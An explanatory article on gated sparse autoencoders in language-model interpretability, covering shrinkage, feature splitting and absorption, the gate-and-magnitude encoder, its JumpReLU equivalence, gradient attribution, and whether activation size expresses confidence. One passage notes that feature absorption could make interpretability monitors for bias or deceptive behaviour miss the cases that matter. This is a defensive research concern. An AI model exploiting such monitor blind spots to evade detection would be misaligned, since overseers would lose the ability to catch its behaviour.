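# Gated sparse autoencoders and whether graded activations keep concepts whole

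## Sparse autoencoders and the ways a concept gets divided

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction will match something a person could name, such as "text in Arabic" or "words that start with S". SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract thousands of directions from a very small language model and argued that most of them made sense to people. Several redesigns followed, including the gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.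 A gated SAE computes whether to use a direction separately from how strongly to use it.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector, which later layers use. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector has 512 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in 512-dimensional space.

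Trying to interpret such a list by asking what each neuron responds to mostly fails. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and gives each concept its own direction in the space instead of its own neuron.

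A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks use this extra room. They gave a toy network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

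This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring arrow, even when neither neighbouring feature is present. Sparsity makes the arrangement workable because rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings.

It is less certain how far this describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without crowding, when perpendicular directions lie at an angle to the neurons. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition from an SAE would be useful even if part of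 the network's computation works in some other way.

### The standard SAE

Suppose an activation vector x really is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock. Then one can try to learn the stock:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each term belongs to one latent, the basic unit of an SAE. A latent has a direction d, which stays fixed after training, and a nonnegative activation f, which the SAE computes for each input. A latent "fires" when its activation is above zero. An SAE usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

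Two steps produce the sum. The encoder turns the activation vector into latent activations, and the decoder turns those back into an estimate of the vector, written x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is a pattern, and the encoder gives the input a higher score the better it matches that pattern. The vector b_enc shifts the scores up or down, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The resulting scores are the latents' activations. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activation, sums the results, and adds a constant offset b_dec.

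Nothing in these equations forces most activations to be zero. That is the job of the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error between the real vector and the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Training also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing its output, by halving its activations and doubling the length of its directions. This combination of a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty is the standard SAE, the baseline for the gated design.

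Two numbers usually summarise how well an SAE has trained. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss" here means the language model's error in predicting the next token, and "with zeros" means that the experimenter has set the activation to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with the activation zeroed and 3.35 with the SAE's reconstruction in its place. The SAE has added 0.35 out of a possible 7, so it recovers 95%. Because zeroing a layer usually does severe damage, an SAE can score in the nineties and still make the model noticeably worse.

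Neither number depends on what the latents mean. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could assign a separate latent to every possible input, reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, and explain nothing. They consider the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction a necessary but insufficient test of an SAE.

### Shrinkage

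Researchers would like to penalise L0 itself, but gradient-based training requires a slope, and a count jumps from 0 to 1 with no slope in between. The L1 penalty is a workable substitute, but it depends on the size of each activation. Latents with activations of 1 and 10 each add one to L0, but the second adds ten times as much to the L1 penalty. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by making activations too small, an effect called shrinkage.

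One latent is enough to see it. Let the true strength of the input along the latent's direction be 1, let the latent output f, and set λ to 1. The loss is

(1 − f)² + f

At f = 1 the reconstruction is perfect, but the penalty makes the loss 1. At f = 1/2 the squared error is 1/4 and the penalty is 1/2, so the loss is 3/4. This is the lowest possible loss, because the derivative, −2(1 − f) + 1, is zero only at f = 1/2. Training therefore settles on half the correct value, even though it could reach the correct one.

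*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) extended the calculation to other strengths. With the loss as written above, a true strength g comes out as g − λ/2, or as zero if g is smaller than λ/2. Because the deduction is a flat amount, faint instances of a concept lose the largest share of their strength, and the faintest drop out of the description. At λ = 1, a strength of 10 becomes 9.5, while 0.6 becomes 0.1 and 0.4 becomes zero.

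Wright and Sharkey observed this shrinkage in standard SAEs trained on all six layers of Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the real vectors. They then gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor and trained these factors and the decoder without the penalty. This closed about 24% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. The one-latent calculation only roughly matches their measurements. It implies that a latent's shrinkage shouldn't depend on how often it fires, but in their data the correction a latent needed rose with its firing frequency, with a correlation of 0.79.

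### Whether a latent is used, and how strongly

The latents of a standard SAE can output any non-negative number, so activations were already graded before the gated SAE was introduced. For example, activations of the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail range from barely above zero to well past 5.

Asking whether a latent is binary or graded combines two questions, whether the SAE uses the latent on a given input and how strongly. In both standard and gated SAEs, the first has a yes-or-no answer and the second has a numerical one. A standard SAE uses a single output for both, which is zero when the latent is unused and otherwise gives its strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that the L1 penalty is needed to keep too many latents from firing, but that its effect on their strength is only harmful, because it causes shrinkage. They therefore separate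 a gate, which outputs 1 or 0, from a magnitude, which gives the latent's strength when the gate is open.

### Splitting and absorption

Shrinkage distorts the size of a latent's contribution. An SAE can also misrepresent the boundaries of a concept by splitting it across different latents.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents replace one broad latent and divide its cases among them. A small SAE may have a latent for mathematics, while a larger one trained on the same model may have separate latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics. Bricken and colleagues introduced the term after observing this with base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another more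 to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode into readable text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for.

Splitting can be informative. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They saw no great harm in this, because anyone looking for the letter can find both latents and combine them. Shi and colleagues are more wary because, although a split may reflect a real distinction inside the language model, the training loss can also favour splitting when there is no finer distinction to find.

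Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution there. Chanin and colleagues, who named it, examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found a latent that appeared to stand for "starts with S". It fired on many S-words but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Its alignment with the concept was about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so the reconstruction still contained roughly the usual amount of "starts with S".

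The sparsity penalty explains why training would produce this odd result. Representing "short" with a general latent and a specific one takes two active latents. If the specific latent carries both meanings, the SAE can reconstruct the input just as well with one. The same applies wherever one concept implies another. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the sparsity penalty favors learning latents for "pig" and "mammal except pig" over latents for "pig" and "mammal".

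Some cases are hard to classify. The Arabic-script latent fails to fire on the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic latent fires in exactly those places. This could be a sensible split between two latents or a gap in the main one, depending on whether a person would have expected the main latent to cover the prefix. Anyone who had labelled it "Arabic script" surely would have expected that.

### What a divided concept costs

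Someone who wants to detect a concept will naturally pick the latent that seems to match it and watch whether it fires. This catches only some of the cases if the concept is split, and if the concept is absorbed, the latent misses cases that follow no rule a person would guess. Researchers commonly label a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most. For the "starts with S" latent, every one of those inputs could start with S, because the misses appear only in inputs where the latent is off. This hardly matters for spelling, but Chanin and colleagues are worried about monitors for bias or deceptive behaviour, where the missed cases might be the ones that matter.

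An experimenter can try to delete a concept from a model's computation by setting a latent to zero, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that this works completely only if the experimenter has found every latent that carries the concept. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in which a simple two-valued property of position in the sentence was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts. Changing the model's behaviour, by contrast, may only require steering a few of the main latents, so successful steering is weak evidence that a single latent carried the whole concept.

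An integrated representation would instead use one latent for a whole concept, across all its cases and strengths. Gating might help, because shrinkage erases faint instances of a concept and a gated SAE does not apply the L1 penalty to the magnitudes. But the gate is still trained under a penalty for using latents, and the "starts with S" latent failed to activate on "short" because using one fewer latent reduced that kind of penalty. It is therefore unclear whether a learned gate yields integrated representations or only measures the pieces more accurately.

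## How a gated sparse autoencoder decides what is active

A gated SAE has the same decoder as a standard SAE but a different encoder, which computes a gate and a magnitude for each latent and multiplies them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the idea from gated linear units, a kind of neural-network layer in which one set of outputs multiplies another. The conference version of their paper has a different title, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

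### The gate and the magnitude

The encoder starts by subtracting the decoder's constant offset b_dec from the activation vector x, as a standard SAE does. For each latent it then computes:

p = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

gate = 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0

magnitude = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

f = gate × magnitude

The gate's pre-activation, p, is a measure of how well the input matches the latent's pattern, plus a bias. The Heaviside step function turns p into 1 if it is positive, however large, and 0 otherwise.

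Suppose three latents have gate pre-activations of 2.3, 0.1 and −0.4, and magnitudes of 1.7, 3.0 and 0.8. Their gates are 1, 1 and 0, so their activations are 1.7, 3.0 and 0. The second latent has the strongest activation, although its gate pre-activation is barely above zero. The third contributes nothing because its gate is closed, even though its magnitude is well above zero.

The gate could be a sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, instead of a hard step. It would then take values such as 0.2 or 0.7, and "graded feature selection" would be an accurate description. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues discussed the design on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, co-author Rohin Shah mentioned a sigmoid gate as a possible alternative that would have made training simpler. He also explained that the L1 penalty needs to control only one bit of information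 per latent, whether it is on or off, and that the step extracts exactly that bit from the penalised part of the encoder. Later work has kept the hard step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, writes the gate as an indicator that equals 1 or 0.

### One pattern for both parts

Two separate encoder matrices would make the SAE about 50% larger. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid almost all of this cost by deriving one matrix from the other:

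(row i of W_mag) = exp(r_i) × (row i of W_gate)

Here r_i is a learned number for latent i, from the list the paper calls r_mag. The exponential keeps the multiplier positive, so the two rows always point in the same direction and differ only in length. A standard SAE with 4,096 latents and 512-entry activation vectors has about 4.2 million parameters. A separate magnitude matrix with its own biases would add about 2.1 million more. The shared version adds 8,192, one scale and one extra bias for each latent.

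Sharing also restricts what a latent can represent. With separate matrices, a latent's gate could open for Arabic script while its magnitude measured something unrelated, such as how formal the text is. Shared weights make both depend on how well the input matches one pattern. The gate opens if the match is good enough, and the magnitude converts the match into a strength. Separate matrices brought no improvement in the team's tests, so the restriction seems to do little harm.

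### Training a gate that has no slope

The gate's step, like a count of active latents, gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. If p moves from 0.30 to 0.31, the gate remains 1 and the reconstruction stays exactly the same. An obvious loss for a gated SAE would combine the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty on the gate's output, but neither part would send any training signal back through the step. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this loss instead:

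loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ‖ReLU(p)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(p))‖²

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂(f)‖², is the squared error of the SAE's real output. It trains the magnitudes and the decoder. The loss does not penalize the magnitudes themselves, so training does not push them below the values that reconstruct x best.

The sparsity term, λ‖ReLU(p)‖₁, applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activation. ReLU has a nonzero gradient wherever p is positive, so training can lower p until the gate closes. As Shah pointed out in the forum discussion, this term could not train the gate by itself. With no other training signal, the gate would minimise the penalty by staying closed on every input, and the SAE would use no latents.

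The auxiliary term pushes in the opposite direction. It measures the squared error of a second reconstruction, which the decoder makes from ReLU(p) instead of the real activations. Closing the gate of a latent that would help rebuild x increases this error. Training treats the decoder as a constant ("frozen") in this term, because otherwise its directions would adapt to values that the L1 penalty has distorted. Unfreezing the decoder made the SAE perform worse in the team's tests.

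The quantity p is graded during training, but only its sign matters in the finished SAE. In the same discussion, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks pointed out that replacing the gate's step with a ReLU gives the encoder of a standard SAE, and that the sparsity and auxiliary terms together are the standard SAE's loss with a frozen decoder. A gated SAE therefore contains something very like a standard encoder, including its shrinkage, but uses it only to determine which latents are above zero. It gets their strengths from the magnitudes.

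The one-latent calculation used earlier for shrinkage shows what this achieves. Let the true strength of the input along the latent's direction be g. The sparsity and auxiliary terms together are

(g − p)² + λp

for positive p, and they are lowest at p = g − λ/2. That is the same shrunken value that a standard SAE would output. The gate is open whenever it is positive, and the reconstruction term then sets the magnitude to g. With λ = 1, a true strength of 10 comes out as 10 instead of 9.5, and 0.6 comes out as 0.6 instead of 0.1. A true strength of 0.4 comes out as zero in both designs. In this simple case, gating restores the size of every instance that passes the gate, but it recovers none of the faint instances that the penalty removes.

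Marks remained somewhat dissatisfied with the auxiliary term because it trains p to reconstruct x well, which p doesn't need to do. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the paper's lead author, replied that L1-penalised reconstruction was already known to be reasonably good at teaching a standard encoder which latents should be on, and that better auxiliary tasks or entirely different losses might exist. The theory behind the gate is therefore fairly loose, since the team reused a training signal that was known to work for detection.

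Weight sharing also means that the gate and magnitude are not completely separate. The shared pattern appears in all three terms of the loss, so the L1 penalty still influences it somewhat. Only the scale r_i, the bias b_mag and the decoder are free of the penalty's direct effect. The scale is useful partly because a larger r_i can lengthen the magnitude's copy of the pattern again if the penalty shortens the shared one.

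Because of the extra reconstruction, each training step runs the decoder twice and needs about 50% more computation than a step for a standard SAE with the same number of latents. Total training time usually rises by much less, because much of it is spent generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

### The same encoder as a single jump

With shared weights, the gate and the magnitude collapse into one function. Let s be the match between the input and the shared pattern, before any bias. The gate opens when

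s + b_gate > 0

and the magnitude, before its ReLU, is

z = exp(r)s + b_mag

Since exp(r) is positive, multiplying the gate's condition by it changes nothing about when the gate opens. The condition becomes exp(r)s + exp(r)b_gate > 0. Replacing exp(r)s with z − b_mag gives

z > b_mag − exp(r)b_gate

The right-hand side is a constant for each latent, called the threshold θ. If θ is positive, the latent outputs zero when z is at or below θ and outputs z in full when z is above it. This is the JumpReLU function, which other researchers had already used for different purposes. After training, a single pattern, a bias and a threshold can therefore replace the gate and magnitude of each latent without changing its output.

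Suppose exp(r) = 2, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0, so that θ = 0 − 2 × (−0.5) = 1. An input with s = 0.45 has z = 0.9 and a gate pre-activation of −0.05, so the gate is closed and the output is 0. An input with s = 0.55 has z = 1.1 and a gate pre-activation of 0.05, so the gate is open and the output is 1.1. A small difference in s therefore changes the output from zero to a substantial activation.

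A ReLU that starts firing at 1 gives 0 for an input of 0.9 and only 0.1 for an input of 1.1. Its output is the input's distance above the starting point, so raising that point lowers every positive output. A standard SAE has to use one bias to set both when a latent starts firing and how strongly it fires. A gated SAE has a separate bias for each.

Training may or may not use this freedom. In the forum discussion, Rajamanoharan noted that setting b_mag equal to exp(r)b_gate removes the jump entirely. In the example, b_mag is then −1, and the input with s = 0.55 gives 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1, exactly as the ReLU does. If b_mag is lower still, the gate can open while the magnitude is zero, and the latent stays inactive. With b_mag = −1.4, the same input opens the gate but gives z = −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero. An open gate is therefore necessary for a latent to fire but not always sufficient.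 *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about a variant with a gate on each side of zero. The gate's thresholds and the magnitude's ReLU together determine which latents are active, but the thresholds don't reduce the strength of those that are.

A positive threshold also rules out weak activations. When θ = 1, a latent can output 0, 1.1 or 7, but never 0.3. Activations in a standard SAE can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a gated SAE with positive thresholds is less graded in that range. Describing gated features as "partially active" can obscure this, because the phrase applies only to the magnitude. The gate is either on or off, so a latent with an activation of 1.1 is just as fully selected as one with an activation of 7.

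### A toy case for the jump

Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue informally that removing weak activations should help, using an example with one concept and one fixed direction. They imagine measuring how far each activation vector extends along that direction. The concept is present half the time. When it is absent, interference from other active concepts spreads the measurements in a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the measurements are centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

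A good encoder would output the measurement when the concept is present and zero when it is absent. A ReLU that starts at 0 gets almost every strength right, but it also fires on half of the inputs from which the concept is absent. Moving its starting point to 1 reduces those false firings to about 16% and misses only about 2% of the inputs that do contain the concept. Unfortunately, it also turns a typical strength of 2 into 1. Doubling the slope corrects the typical case but distorts the others:

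| Measurement | ReLU starting at 0 | ReLU starting at 1, slope 2 | JumpReLU with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The steeper ReLU understates a strength of 1.5 by a third and overstates a strength of 3 by a third. No slope can correct both errors, because the line has to start from zero where the latent begins to fire. The JumpReLU has the same cut-off without the distortion.

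The argument fits the observation that latents in real SAEs often look clean at high activations and noisy near zero, as the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculate that a ReLU has to start firing in the region where inputs with and without the concept overlap, because starting any higher would distort the strong activations. The L1 penalty does little to discourage these false firings, since it is very small for small activations. They hope that a gated SAE will have less of this problem, because it can set its cut-off well above the point from which it measures strength.

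They had not tested the toy model empirically and warn that it "could be totally off". They chose the threshold and slope for ease of explanation, so other values may work better. A real concept is usually present far less than half the time. They also held the latent's direction fixed, whereas a real gated SAE learns its directions, and their experiments suggest that much of its advantage comes from learning better ones. Finally, they assumed that the concept's strength varies continuously, although they suspect that most concepts are closer to yes-or-no properties.

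They also caution that firing when the concept is absent improves the reconstruction, because the interference is part of the activation vector that the SAE has to rebuild. But those firings raise L0, so the case for the jump is that it allows accurate reconstruction with fewer active latents. The toy example has only one concept and one latent, so it can't show whether training would divide a concept among several latents.

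### Other ways to choose latents

If a gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU, one could skip the gate and learn the threshold directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) did this in *Jumping Ahead*. Their JumpReLU SAE has no auxiliary reconstruction, and its penalty is λ times L0, the number of active latents.

As with the gate, this loss is flat almost everywhere for any single input as the threshold moves, and it jumps where the latent switches off. But the average loss over a large collection of inputs changes smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly always switches a latent off for a few of them. The training procedure estimates that change from inputs within a very narrow window around the threshold. If switching the latent off would reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, the threshold rises. Otherwise it falls. Researchers call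 this method a straight-through estimator, meaning that the SAE uses the real step to compute its output and a substitute slope to compute the gradient.

An L0 penalty, which counts active latents, also leaves out faint instances of a concept. In the one-latent case, leaving out a strength of g adds g² to the reconstruction error, and including it adds a penalty of λ, so the latent should fire only if g² is greater than λ. The L0 penalty moves the cut-off and removes shrinkage above it.

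The encoder in a TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), which studies standard, TopK and gated SAEs on image models, describes this explicit control as the design's distinguishing feature. Because only the largest values are kept, the cut-off for each latent depends on the values of the others. A value of 1.1 might be kept on an input where few other latents respond and set to zero on an input where many do.

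A fully binary SAE would go further and drop the magnitudes. Each active latent would then add the same fixed vector to the reconstruction, so two inputs with the same active latents would get identical reconstructions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention the idea only to explain why they think exact strengths matter. They note that if strengths carried nothing useful, one could round the activations of a trained SAE to a few fixed values. A 2023 project by Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman did use discrete features in language models, and the gated SAE paper cites it.

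| Design | Is the latent active? | How strongly? | What keeps most latents off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes or no, depending on whether its one output is above zero | Graded, with shrinkage | L1 penalty on the activation |
| Gated | Yes or no, depending on the gate and a non-zero magnitude | Graded, usually with a minimum | L1 penalty on the gate's pre-activation |
| JumpReLU | Yes or no, depending on a learned threshold | Graded, with a minimum | L0 penalty |
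| TopK | Yes or no, depending on its rank among all latents | Graded | A fixed number k |
| Fully binary | Yes or no | Not graded | Depends on the design |

Researchers can change the training method and still keep the binary gate. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained gated SAEs on an image network that had learned from more than 100,000 images of neurons derived from stem cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. Their gate outputs 1 or 0 whenever the SAE processes an image, so no latent is ever partly selected. Only in the gradient calculation do they replace the step with the slope of a sigmoid, which lets the reconstruction error train the gate directly. The auxiliary term can then serve a different purpose, which is to keep gates from getting stuck shut.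 It takes the 32 largest magnitudes among latents whose gates are closed and trains those latents to reconstruct the input.

### What the jump does to attribution

The jump creates a practical problem for researchers who use gradients to find which latents matter. Integrated gradients, a common method, moves a quantity gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the slopes along the way. For smooth functions, the total equals the true change. When the z of the latent with a threshold of 1 moves from 0 to 1.1, the slope is 0 up to the threshold and 1 above it, so the slopes add up to 0.1. The latent's output changes by 1.1, so the total leaves out the jump, which accounts for nearly all of the effect.

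In the forum discussion, Marks first expected that sampling enough points on both sides of the threshold would solve this. Co-author Neel Nanda replied that it wouldn't, because the method uses only slopes, and a ReLU and a JumpReLU can have the same slopes everywhere except at the jump. Marks agreed. Attribution patching, a faster method that multiplies a single slope by the size of a change, has the same weakness. If z drops from 1.1 to 0.9, it predicts that the output will fall by 0.2, but the output falls by 1.1. Making the change and rerunning the model avoids this error, but is much slower for thousands of latents.

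A related worry is that an encoder whose output can jump might fit the activations in a way that doesn't reflect how the language model works, since language models contain no step functions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no evidence of this when they tested on held-out text or inspected latents by hand. They acknowledge that neither check establishes whether the latents correspond to quantities that the model's computation depends on.

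## Whether the size of an activation expresses confidence

The gate of a gated SAE is either open or closed, so any doubt about whether a concept is present would have to appear in the magnitude. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that most concepts are "essentially binary", such as whether a text is about basketball, and that the coefficient of a concept's direction represents the language model's confidence that the concept is present. A report of a basketball game would produce a large coefficient, and a sentence that mentions only a hoop and a court would produce a small one.

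The idea that an activation's size expresses confidence is an intuition from an appendix, not an experimental result. The team says that understanding it better is a promising direction for future work. They allow for exceptions because they think at least some concepts in language models are continuous, and they cite Gurnee and Tegmark's work on how models represent space and time. For example, a latitude or a date can be larger or smaller without any change in the model's confidence.

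Whether activation size expresses confidence affects how to choose the threshold at which a latent triggers an alert. If activations tracked the probability that a concept is present, one could set the threshold at 90%. Otherwise, the same activation might mean that one concept is almost certainly present and that another is unlikely to be.

### Confidence, intensity and reconstruction

An activation of 2 on a basketball latent could reflect how likely the text is to be about basketball, or how much of the text is about it. It could also be just the multiple of the latent's direction that best reconstructs the activation vector.

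Training only fits the multiple of a feature's direction. The loss contains no labels and doesn't compare activations with probabilities. An activation's size can express confidence or intensity only if the language model stores that quantity as length along a direction and the SAE has found that direction.

Confidence can also vary independently of intensity. A reader would be confident that "The soup was fine" is mild praise, but unsure whether "Well, that was quite a performance" is strong praise or strong scorn. We cannot tell from a single number whether a sentiment is weak but certain or strong but doubtful.

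A gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent, the gate's pre-activation and the magnitude. With shared weights, both depend on the same match between the input and the latent's pattern, so the gate can't represent confidence while the magnitude represents intensity. Separate encoder matrices would make that possible, but the loss still wouldn't train the SAE to separate the two.

Activations of different latents are not on a common scale either. In the absorption example, the "short" latent fired five times as strongly, but this does not mean the model was five times as sure of the word as of its first letter. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, point out that some latents in ordinary SAEs have inherently large activations, which causes trouble for any method that picks the "most active" latents by raw size.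 They rescaled the activations of every latent in a standard SAE to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then asked a language model to judge how well each latent fitted its label. Across five layers and two judges, the average score rose in seven of the ten comparisons and fell in three.

### Applying Bayes' rule to the toy model

The toy example behind the jump offers a way to check the confidence interpretation with numbers. Its measurements are centred on 0 when the concept is absent (standard deviation 1) and on 2 when it is present (standard deviation 0.5). Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not turn these curves into probabilities. The figures below are an additional calculation, which uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior odds of the concept by the ratio of the two curves' heights at the measured value x:

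new odds = prior odds × 2 exp(x²/2 − 2(x − 2)²)

The factor of 2 is there because the curve for "present" is half as wide and therefore twice as tall. At x = 2, the ratio is 2e², or about 14.8. If the concept is present half the time, the prior odds are 1 and the probability is 14.8/15.8, or about 0.94.

| Measurement | Probability if the concept is present in 50% of inputs | Probability if it is present in 1% of inputs |
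|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

With even prior odds, the probability rises steeply up to a measurement of 2 and hardly changes between 2 and 3, although a JumpReLU's output grows by half over that range. The probability peaks at about 2.7 and then falls. A measurement of 4 is four standard deviations from each centre, so only the factor of 2 distinguishes the two explanations, and the odds are 2 to 1.

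The fall has limited importance because only about 3 in 100,000 inputs in the toy model have a measurement above 4, and because it depends on the curves having different widths. If both curves had a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the odds would be 2x − 2 for a concept present half the time. The probability would then keep rising with the measurement, to 0.88 at 2, 0.98 at 3 and 0.998 at 4. A larger magnitude would always mean greater confidence, although doubling the magnitude would not double the confidence.

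The base rate is a bigger problem. If 1% of inputs contain the concept, a measurement of 2 means the concept is present with a probability of only 0.13, even though 2 is the typical value when it is present. No measurement raises that probability above about 0.23. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept, and a latent with a threshold of 1 fires on about 98 of them. It also fires on about 1,570 of the other 9,900, so only 6% of its firings are correct. The latent has no shrinkage, because it reproduces every measurement above the threshold exactly, but it is still a poor guide to whether the concept is present.

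Training can raise the threshold to remove some of these false firings, but the magnitude above the threshold stays the same. The same activation would therefore still correspond to different probabilities for a common concept and a rare one. Interference may be weaker in real SAEs, so the 13% is not an estimate for them. In real SAEs too, a magnitude can be read as a probability only after someone has calibrated each latent with labelled examples.

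*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, by Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, provides some of the measurements needed to tell whether the size of an activation expresses confidence. It compares how activations are distributed for different concepts in SAEs and in the underlying language models, and scores how well the concepts separate using the Jensen–Shannon measure of the difference between two distributions. Well-separated distributions make confident judgements possible, but those judgements also require knowing how common the concept is.

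### What latents respond to at low, middle and high activations

If the size of an activation reflects confidence, weak activations should occur in doubtful cases. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent is clean at high activations and noisy near zero, which seems compatible with this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention a similar pattern in a sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues studied in 2023.

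A better-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in one of the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review of that work, argues that the name fits only the latent's very high activations. The reviewer estimates by eye from a graph that these make up less than 10% of the latent's activations, and warns that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

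This latent also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which fits the confidence interpretation badly. Text about a different landmark gives little evidence that the subject is the bridge, but the two subjects are related, and their directions may overlap. The latent seems to respond to how central an example is to the concept, which is closer to intensity than to probability.

Researchers have paid less attention to the middle of the range. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) divided the activation range of one latent for SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, into ten bands. In the top seven, the latent fired on several kinds of token inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. In the lower bands, it fired in a wider range of contexts unrelated to code. This latent's association with docstrings therefore holds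 through the middle of the range but not near the bottom. Quirke and colleagues chose the latent to illustrate a problem, so it is weak evidence of how often latents behave this way.

Low confidence may still explain some weak activations. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, compared the latents that fire on the same text in different languages and found that the overlap grows as the sample gets longer. They suggest this may be because spurious activations dominate the comparison. These activations could come from low confidence in the model or from imperfections in the SAE's dictionary of directions. Their comparison does not establish how much each contributes.

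Interference also produces weak activations, and these do not reflect uncertainty. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, an active concept produces a reading of 0.31 along neighbouring directions even though the neighbouring concepts are entirely absent, so the reading does not mean a 31% chance that one of them is there. Shi and colleagues add that in such toy models a nonlinear decoder suppresses small interference but also shrinks the real values. A gate can avoid this shrinkage, but any interference that passes the threshold keeps its full size.

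An experiment could separate these explanations by examining what the weak cases have in common. If activation size expresses confidence, the weak cases should be ambiguous to a human reader too, and the activation should change once later words settle the question. If the latent responds to related subjects, the weak cases should be clear examples of those subjects. If interference is responsible, they should coincide with strong activations of latents whose directions overlap with this one's. Unrelated contexts in the lowest bands, like those of the docstring latent, look more like interference or a faulty dictionary than low confidence.

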